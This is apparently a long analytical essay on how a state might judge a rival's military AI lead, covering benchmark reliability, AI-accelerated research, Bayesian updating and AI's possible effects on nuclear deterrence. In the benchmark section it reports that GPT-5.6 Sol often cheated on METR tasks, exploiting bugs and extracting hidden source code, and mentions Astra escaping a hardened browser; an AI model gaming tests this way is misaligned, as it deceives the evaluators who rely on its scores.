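Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of a country's computing resources. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time from a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose until they are ready. The second measure matters in a crisis, when a country with fewer chips but close ties between its data centres and its armed forces might be able to act sooner.

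A state that only counts a rival's chips can still miss a sharp change in the pace of progress. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. A foreign analyst who tracked only the company's data centres would not have detected this acceleration.

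Released models would not have shown it clearly either. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not yet released when METR's findings came out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress and one jump. The unreleased models made that explanation untenable. An outsider's knowledge of the leader's best system may therefore be several months out of date, which could matter a great deal if short leads are decisive.

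Even inspectors invited by the company may struggle to reach a firm answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Before the report was published, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A rival government would need spies or hackers to get what Anthropic showed METR, and would then have the same trouble interpreting it.

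Some information about a rival's secret models might still leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secret models as harder to monitor than released ones, but lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and cyber espionage as ways to learn about them. Operational use is probably the hardest to discover. A government that uses AI to read its rival's messages has good reason to hide it, and the rival may not notice, or may blame a human spy.

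### Why open tests give different answers

Secrecy makes a rival's AI lead hard to judge, but so does disagreement among experts, who can differ widely about what a model can do even when they have full access to it. Two well-known tests from 2026 illustrate this.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a series of moves. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many moves a model needs as well as whether it finishes, so random trial and error does badly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model in September 2026, a best score of 62.7 per cent and another of 99.9 per cent.

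The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, even when its reasoning setting was turned off. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

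ARC Prize considers both figures valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter gives a better idea of what one model can do with tools designed for it. An intelligence agency should therefore use the same harness for its own country's model and its rival's to measure the gap between them. But to judge how dangerous the rival's system is, it should assume that the rival's engineers have built the best harness they can.

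Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the gap between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. The mixed comparison made Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but when both used the Standard harness, it was about eight times as high.

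A trailing state could just as easily underestimate a rival's model, perhaps badly, by testing it without the settings that help it perform well. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score tripled once the company let it retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support the view that such settings matter.

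The other measure, METR's time horizon, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. Given a task that takes a person two hours, a model with a two-hour horizon might finish in a few minutes, or fail.

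In June, METR (2026) produced three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. When it excluded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. When it counted them as successes, the horizon exceeded 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these estimates as robust, and it judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of comparable models.

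Which figure should worry a rival depends on the military task. Hacking is largely a matter of exploiting bugs and getting at hidden information, so some of Sol's cheating shows skill that an attacker would want. But a model that cheats while planning fuel deliveries might produce a plan that meets the formal requirements and leaves the tanks without fuel. The time horizon doesn't show whether a model's cheating would help or harm a military operation.

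The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its time-horizon estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5, although the models had not changed. The new tasks also made progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may take some time to test a new model, or may not test it at all.

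A further difficulty is that most tests use tasks with answers that a computer can check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

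Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, and METR found an acceleration there that counts against his argument. Still, war is at least as messy as office research, and the enemy is trying to make the system fail. A benchmark score is therefore better evidence of a lead in finding software flaws, where success is easy to check, than of a lead in commanding an army.

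### The leader's choice to conceal or reveal

The leader also influences what its rival believes. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine how states manage secret military capabilities in peacetime. A state that reveals a capability may frighten its rival into caution or concessions. But the rival can then look for a countermeasure, and the capability may be useless by the time a war begins. Revealing a capability is more attractive when the rival can do little to counter it or when the state has a substitute.

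Cyber capabilities are especially hard to judge because a cyberattack usually depends on a flaw that the defender doesn't know about. Suppose a leading state threatens to switch off its rival's power grid, and the rival doesn't believe it. The leader could prove its ability by describing the flaw it would use, but the rival's engineers would then fix it. If the leader gives no details, the rival can't tell the threat from a bluff. By contrast, a state can display a missile in a parade without giving its rival a way to stop it.

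Cyber threats are hard to believe even when they are true, which limits their value for both deterrence and compellence. Lonergan makes the same point about military AI more broadly, because its opacity and the incentives for secrecy make it difficult to show a capability to an adversary. The trailing state may correctly call a bluff, but it may also dismiss a genuine warning and suffer an attack that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

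Advanced AI could weaken this dilemma. If a model can find new flaws within days, its owner can give one away as a demonstration and soon find another. The leader can also reveal a general skill while hiding the particular flaws. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser had a somewhat similar effect, though OpenAI was following its own safety rules rather than threatening anyone. A rival that reads such an announcement learns that the American government might have access to a similar tool, but not where its own network is vulnerable.

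Those ahead in AI have reasons to conceal their progress that have little to do with war plans. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that material was cut from METR's findings because it was commercially sensitive and might have given others "a roadmap" for moving faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. A leading state might also hide its progress to avoid provoking an attack on its AI programme.

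Pruet and colleagues consider it difficult to judge when revealing information about a capability is stabilising. If the trailing state has overestimated the leader's ability, openness could reassure it, provided it believes what it sees. But if the lead is close to decisive, openness would confirm the trailing state's fears.

### How much should one sign change an estimate?

No single observation can show whether a rival's lead is decisive, so a trailing state has to combine several weak ones. Bayes' rule shows how much each should count. As an illustration, suppose analysts initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the lead is decisive, and then the rival suddenly stops publishing on military AI. If they expect this in 80 per cent of cases where the lead is decisive and in 20 per cent of cases where it isn't, they should raise their estimate to about 31 per cent.

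In 1,000 situations of this kind, the lead would be decisive in 100, and the indicator would appear in 80 of those. It would also appear in 180 of the other 900. The analysts would therefore see it 260 times, and the lead would be decisive in 80 of those cases, or about 31 per cent. The indicator is four times as common when the lead is decisive, but a lead is still probably not decisive when the indicator appears, because only 10 per cent of all the leads are.

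Now suppose a second, independent indicator of the same quality appears. It would show up in 64 of the 80 cases with a decisive lead and in 36 of the 180 without one. Of those 100 cases, 64 have a decisive lead, so the estimate rises to 64 per cent.

The second indicator adds much less if it comes from the same source as the first. If two newspapers report the same leaked document, the second report adds nothing and the estimate stays at 31 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the second source copied the first, and it is otherwise independent, the estimate rises to 40 per cent. Shared sources are a real danger with AI, because a news story, a think-tank paper and an intelligence summary may all go back to one company's announcement. Anyone who counted each repetition of the faulty comparison between Astra and Sol as new evidence would have become very confident in a false claim.

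The indicator's usefulness also depends on how the leader behaves. If the leader tends to bluff, the indicator might appear in 60 per cent of cases without a decisive lead, and seeing it would raise the estimated chance of one only to 13 per cent. If the leader is good at hiding, the indicator might appear in just 30 per cent of cases with a decisive lead, and the analysts could infer very little from its absence.

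| Evidence | Chance that the lead is decisive |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One indicator | 31% |
| Two independent indicators | 64% |
| Two indicators, the second a copy of the first | 31% |
| Two indicators, the second a copy half the time | 40% |
| No indicator, from a leader that hides little | 3% |
| No indicator, from a leader that hides well | 9% |
| One indicator, from a leader that often bluffs | 13% |

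The starting belief also matters a lot. Analysts who began at 30 per cent would reach 63 per cent after one indicator, while those who began at 1 per cent would reach only 4 per cent. A military that already fears its rival and a finance ministry that doubts the technology could therefore see the same evidence and recommend opposite policies. Rendall and colleagues note that governments are also likely to disagree with each other about how AI affects the balance of power, because it can't easily be counted like planes or missiles, and that two states might go to war because each expects to win.

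### The costs of getting it wrong

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an example of overestimating a rival's lead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his missile factories. American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, analysts using photographs from the first spy satellites put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The United States already had more, and had been ahead all along while behaving as if it were behind.

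The mistake helped to justify an expensive American build-up to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up its own forces on a similar scale. Similar fears drove the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several of its scientists later blamed much of the project's lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI.

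Underestimating a rival carries different risks. A trailing state may leave its networks unprotected, or resist a demand because it believes the leader can't enforce it. The American error about the first Soviet bomb did less harm than it might have, because the air samples revealed it within weeks. A state that underestimates a rival's AI may not discover its mistake until the rival uses that AI.

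Which error is worse depends on what the trailing state does in response. Better network security is useful whether or not the rival has a decisive lead, so even a 31 per cent chance of such a lead can justify the expense. A crash programme costs more and may drive the leader to speed up. An attack on the leader's AI programme can't be undone, so it would need much stronger evidence.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the most dangerous time is the "ambiguous interim" before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. When they can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones, they assume the worst and build up their own forces, which frightens the other side in turn. Striking early may then look safer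 than waiting. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps therefore thinks that faster progress towards AGI could be safer if governments can follow it through published tests, the use of computing power and companies' disclosures. AGI might then help them predict how a rival would react in a crisis. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous, because companies and states in a hurry neglect safety and security. Karl Mueller, another contributor, shares Patell and Guest's concern that even a false belief in a rival's advantage could lead to a preventive attack.

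Kreps is right that ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely, but her remedy depends on developers being open while they progress quickly. At Anthropic in 2026, progress accelerated while the company kept its newest models unreleased and withheld the most informative evidence about them. Kreps recognises that openness is difficult, because a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

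The end of the missile gap also suggests that knowing who is ahead doesn't always reduce tension. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defence, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Both governments now knew that the United States was ahead. Some historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly because Soviet weakness had been exposed in public.

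## What limits a leading state's use of its advantage?

A state that knows it is far ahead in military AI may still be unable to do much with its lead. The strongest limit is nuclear retaliation. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from an American invasion. Before 1945, a state's safety depended largely on its army, economy and allies. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the enemy's larger army and economy matter much less.

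Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each government bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's ruling family, for example, would probably risk more to stay in power than any foreign government would risk to remove it. An AI lead would therefore give a state little leverage over a nuclear-armed rival's vital interests unless the lead also took away the rival's ability to retaliate. A trailing state without nuclear weapons must rely on weaker limits, such as the leading state's losses in battle and the difficulty of governing a hostile population.

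### How AI might defeat nuclear retaliation

A leading state could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, stop the launch orders from getting through, or intercept the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss each method in their interview with 80,000 Hours. A real attack would probably combine them, since each could make up for the others' failures.

China and Russia keep some of their missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels and move at night. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search this material quickly, and it could be trained on pictures of the trucks from China's military parades. Even an approximate location would help, because the attacker could bombard the whole area where a truck might be. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within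 30 kilometres half an hour after the last sighting, but only within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, so the attacker would have to cover a ninth of the area.

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts the sounds that sonar depends on, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI might still locate one by combining faint traces of its sound, the magnetic disturbance from its steel hull, and its surface wake, which a radar satellite may detect. Even without AI, for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

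A cyberattack on the rival's command system could make some of this searching unnecessary. The American system has more than 150 parts, including early-warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An attacker with very capable AI might blind the sensors or block the launch order. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, but the most uncertain. Even a short delay in the rival's response could give the attacker time to destroy weapons that would otherwise have escaped.

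Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. An interceptor must hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and cheap decoys can fly alongside it. AI could help tell the warhead from the decoys and predict the warhead's path. It could also help engineers design cheaper interceptors, which may matter more because a leading state would need very many of them.

### Why a disarming strike might fail

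Fearon argues that nobody could realistically test a plan for a disarming strike. The strike would have thousands of uncertain steps and happen only once, whereas an air traffic control system, which is also complicated, runs every day, so its operators can find and fix the faults. AI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would include the attacker's mistaken beliefs about where the weapons are and how the enemy would react. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and be certain enough to attack.

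The trailing state can also make the search harder with simple methods that don't require AI as good as the leader's. It can cover roads with netting, build fake launchers, drive the real ones faster, and play recordings of submarines underwater. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be impossible for any computer, however powerful. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but he agrees that an attacker would need near certainty about every weapon at once.

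A state can protect its command system by air-gapping it (keeping it physically separate from outside networks). Some orders still have to travel by radio, but Fearon expects strong encryption and printed tables of random codes to protect them. He also points out that the damage from a cyberattack on a command system would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Some forces may not need a new order. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

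Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, apparently in part out of worry about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory along the routes that drug traffickers use. This would be extremely dangerous for that state, because discovery could start the war the devices were meant to prevent.

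Fearon also objects to assuming that future AI will have whatever ability it needs to win. Some limits would remain even for a superintelligence. For example, if a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. But Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

The lack of a realistic test gives the leading state good reason to hold back, but it does not show that a strike would fail, and a reckless government might still try one. The simple countermeasures also depend on having enough time, and Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous periods could arise if the leader's AI improved faster than its rivals adapted. Rivals might not be able to see some improvements. For example, the leader could begin to find launchers in satellite pictures it already had, without putting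 up new satellites that a rival would notice.

### The case that cheaper weapons would endanger deterrence

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues the opposite in AI Frontiers. He thinks nuclear deterrence has survived because a disarming strike was too expensive, rather than physically impossible. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. A state can then defeat its rival's defences by building more missiles, because the rival has to spend ten times as much to keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would pass to the state with the interceptors.

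Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites to find its rival's submarines and missile trucks, and underwater drones to follow the submarines. Missiles fired from its own submarines could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the rival little time to respond. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would make a government more willing to order it.

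His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a surprise attack in peacetime. China and Russia usually keep their missile trucks in garrisons, their bombers at known airfields and many of their submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, but it would also have to hit everything else before the rival could launch. This is a serious reply to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, because much of what they say about mobile launchers applies only once the launchers have left their bases.

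Missile defence would have to improve enormously for the plan to work. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Firing four at each target would raise the chance to about 96 per cent if their misses were independent, but then the whole stock would cover only 11 missiles. He proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. So many would be needed in orbit partly because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

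Pimpale's own figures cast doubt on the tenfold saving. In the accounts of two launch companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of this for nothing, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold saving, the cost of making and operating the products would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that some of the making and operating is office work too, and that parts could become much cheaper. A star tracker, the sensor a satellite uses to find which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, but its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible, but a tenfold cut remains a guess.

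Time is a more serious problem. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by about seven months, and that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. A state seven months behind would get the same savings long before the leader had finished preparing. His argument therefore depends on the lead growing, which he thinks could happen as AI speeds up its own development. The leader would also have to hide 100,000 interceptors or pass them off as something else. If its rival became suspicious and sent out its trucks and submarines, the leader would lose the advantage of a surprise attack in peacetime.

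Even if only part of Pimpale's forecast is right, small nuclear powers could lose the protection of their nuclear weapons well before China or Russia did. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A tenfold saving would cut the cost to about $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford.

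### The chance that a warhead gets through

A disarming strike could destroy nearly all of a rival's warheads and still be likely to let at least one through. Suppose the trailing state has 100 warheads, the strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, and missile defences stop half of those that survive. Each warhead then has a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none arrives is 0.975^100, or about 8 per cent, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 92 per cent.

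To bring this chance below 5 per cent, the leading state must stop each warhead with a probability of about 99.95 per cent. If the strike still destroys only 95 per cent of the warheads, the missile defences must stop about 99 per cent of the rest. Against a larger arsenal of 620 warheads, roughly China's current number, the required probability rises to about 99.992 per cent.

The result is very different if a single failure can disable all the warheads. Suppose the leading state attacks only the command system, with a 95 per cent chance of preventing every launch. The chance of retaliation falls to 5 per cent, but if the attack fails, the trailing state can fire all 100 warheads, and about 50 will get through the same missile defences.

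In an intermediate case, the trailing state puts 20 of its 100 warheads on each of five submarines, and each submarine has a 5 per cent chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is about 23 per cent, and any submarine that escapes will almost certainly get several warheads through.

| How the 100 warheads can fail | Chance that at least one arrives | Average number that arrive, if any do |
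|---|---|---|
| Separately | 92% | 3 |
| In five groups of 20, one on each submarine | 23% | 11 |
| All at once, through the command system | 5% | 50 |

In every case, an average of 2.5 warheads arrive, counting the occasions when none do. The cases differ in whether the leading state faces a nearly certain small disaster or an unlikely enormous one, and a government that would never accept the first may be tempted to risk the second.

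Much of the dispute about AI and nuclear deterrence is over whether an attacker must succeed at many separate tasks. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that it must, so even very good AI is not good enough. Their argument is much less reassuring to someone who thinks AI could find one flaw shared by the whole command system. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack an early-warning system outright, but thinks attacks could confuse or delay it long enough for the missiles to land.

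The leading state's interceptors may also share a weakness. A decoy that fools one may fool every interceptor of the same design, and firing four at each target would then add almost no protection. The leading state also can't be sure that its command attack has a 95 per cent chance of preventing retaliation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that its analysts have overlooked something, such as a backup radio network, that would make the attack fail completely. The chance of retaliation then rises from 5 per cent to 24 per cent.

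No one can calculate how much risk a government would accept. According to Winter-Levy, many academics think the relative size of nuclear arsenals hardly matters as long as some weapons survive, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. He contrasts them with supporters of "damage limitation", long an American policy, who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and who think a state that can limit the damage can make more believable threats. An AI system that reduced retaliation without preventing it might therefore change American behaviour in a crisis, even if it never made a first strike attractive.

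### How trailing states protect their retaliation

A trailing state that fears a disarming strike can build more warheads. In the example with independent failures, doubling the arsenal to 200 raises the chance that at least one warhead arrives from 92 to over 99 per cent. The extra warheads make no difference to the attack on the command system, which still has a 95 per cent chance of preventing every launch. Pimpale also warns that the leader may be able to build interceptors more cheaply than its rival can build missiles, so a larger arsenal might help only for a while.

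The trailing state can spread and hide its weapons so that they are more likely to fail separately, for example by keeping more submarines at sea and more trucks on the road. Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggests that if the leader learned to detect submarines throughout the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put them in Qinghai Lake, where enemy ships could not reach them.

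Delegated launch authority is the most direct answer to an attack on the command system. Suppose commanders could fire ten of the 100 warheads without new orders from the capital. Even if the attack on the command system worked perfectly, the leading state would still have to find those ten. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one and its defences stopped half of the rest, at least one would arrive 22 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the American president's sole authority to order a launch creates a single point of failure, at least for a time. They suggest that the United States could share this authority if it came to fear assassination by AI-guided drones.

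Goldstein and Salib also discuss "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly tells them not to. The Soviet Union developed a similar system, Perimeter. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to Horowitz, most accounts say that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order.

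All these measures make an accident more likely. Trucks that drive faster crash more often. Submarines that communicate less to avoid detection may not hear that a crisis is over. Delegated authority lets a frightened or disloyal officer start a nuclear war, and an automatic system could start one because of a fault. A state might also launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles have landed, but warnings can be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that was not happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors.

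Horowitz expects states to take greater risks with AI when they are less confident that they can retaliate. A government that fears a sudden attack might let AI detect incoming missiles to gain a few minutes. It would have to train the system mostly on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones, and officers who trusted it too much might not question its warnings the way Petrov did. Horowitz thinks most armed forces will be reluctant to go this far, since they want weapons that work and leaders want to stay in control. But a large American AI lead could endanger the United States even if it never planned to attack, because its rivals might make their own forces less safe.

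### What a nuclear arsenal does not protect

Nuclear weapons protect a trailing state's territory and government much better than its interests abroad. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with a large AI lead to win more proxy wars, in which the major powers support opposing sides without fighting each other. If China had such a lead, the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but nobody would believe a US threat of nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

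Fearon similarly thinks that AI could help a state seize marginal territory from a nuclear-armed rival, depending on how much each side cares about the territory. But he thinks that cutting off a rival's trade or attacking its networks may not make it give in on matters it considers vital. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea have little influence over North Korea, even though their combined economy is about a thousand times larger.

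It is unclear how safe such limited conflict would be. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued during the Cold War that nuclear stalemate can make smaller wars more likely, since both sides expect them to stay small. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* disputes this expectation and argues that such fighting raises the risk of unintended nuclear use. For example, a cyberattack by the leading state on radars that guide conventional missiles might also blind the sensors that warn of a nuclear strike. The trailing state might then think a disarming attack had begun.

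### Could a trailing state build nuclear weapons in secret?

A state without nuclear weapons might respond to a rival's AI lead by trying to get them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog examine whether AI could help it do so secretly. A language model could explain steps that used to require experienced engineers, and 3D printing could reduce the need for conspicuous factories. But AI can also help inspectors search satellite pictures and trade records. Allison and Herzog therefore model a race between technologies for hiding a weapons programme and technologies for detecting it.

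In the model, concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with a score of 50. Concealment improves smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional steps, because governments tend to buy new equipment only after a crisis. The chance of discovering a programme depends on the difference between the scores, and a small change in that difference can alter it greatly. In the model's main formula, the chance is about 98 per cent when detection is ten points ahead and about 12 per cent when it is ten points behind.

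The model assumes that a state somewhere in the world begins a secret programme once every 20 years on average. This rate can rise fourfold once concealment is far enough ahead of detection to encourage other states to start their own. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Time for concealment technology to double at first | With ordinary improvements in detection | With early, large investments in detection |
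|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Better detection works well when AI improves slowly and much less well when it improves fast. Allison and Herzog chose the scores and growth rates to explore different futures, not to make predictions, and they left out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics.

The model may also overestimate a state's chances of building a bomb in secret while a powerful AI leader is watching it closely. It assumes that detection improves slowly because international agencies and governments are slow to adopt new tools. A leading state with much better AI than everyone else might find secret programmes far more easily than an average inspector could. Trying to build a bomb would also be dangerous, because discovery could provoke an attack before the first one was ready, as Iran's experience suggests.

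### Limits on conventional victory

A trailing state without nuclear weapons can still hope its rival will find a war too costly or too hard to finish. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AGI to bring real military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate. One reason is that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random loses only a third of the time, however clever the opponent is. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this logic to generals, who vary their plans so that no single enemy strategy always works.

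Even a brilliant military plan can be risky. In 1940 Germany defeated France by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If the French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they might have surrounded the German army. Weisiger argues that AGI might have identified this plan as the best available gamble but could not have made it safe. Military AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

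Randomness protects a trailing state only if the state has several reasonably good options. A small country with one port and one main road can't do much to surprise an enemy that watches both. The comparison with rock-paper-scissors also holds only if both players move at the same time. A leading state with faster sensors and weapons may be able to see its opponent's move and respond before it takes effect.

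Weisiger's point about production is stronger. Enemy fire destroys drones and other equipment quickly, and an opponent will aim first at whatever gives the leader its advantage. Suppose a leading state has 3,000 AI-guided drones and each day loses 200 and receives 50 replacements. It will run out in 20 days, however well the drones perform. The trailing state may therefore survive by outlasting the leader's stocks, especially if it has countermeasures. Aschenbrenner would reply that AI and robots will also transform the factories, but the leader would have to build those factories before the war.

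These limits help a rival with a capable army much more than one with a weak army. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between armed forces that are ready for modern war and those that are not, and he recalls how badly Iraq's army did in 2003. A poorly equipped state may lose its army and capital before the leading state runs short of anything.

Weisiger's last limit applies after the conventional war ends. The United States had more than enough military power to defeat the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not establish the governments it wanted there. He doubds that AI would solve this problem, because even a very well-written message will not persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspect that foreign AI is behind what they read may resist more. This is plausible, but AI could also help an occupier identify and track its opponents, which Weisiger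 does not discuss.

### Why strong states lose to weak ones

Since the Vietnam War, political scientists have studied why strong states sometimes lose to weaker ones. Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that the weak side is fighting for its survival, while the strong side can lose without endangering its own. As the war drags on, people in the stronger country begin to question whether it is worth the money and the deaths, and they press their government to withdraw. The weak side can therefore win without winning battles if it keeps fighting and makes the war expensive until its opponent gives up.

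An AI lead could make a state less likely to give up on a long war. If it fights mainly with drones and robots, fewer of its soldiers will die, and its voters may tolerate a much longer war. It would still have to consider the money it was spending and the other uses it has for its forces. A government that faces little domestic opposition might be even less sensitive to losses and expense, though the Soviet Union was such a government and still withdrew from Afghanistan.

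Ivan Arreguín-Toft offered a different explanation in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He thought Mack's argument did not explain why strong states often behave as if a small war were vital, or why weak sides had become more successful over time. He studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying each side's armed forces by its population, and halved the stronger side's figure before comparing the two because that side might have commitments elsewhere. The strong side won 70.8 per cent of these wars, but its share of wins fell steadily over time.

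| Period | Strong side won | Weak side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
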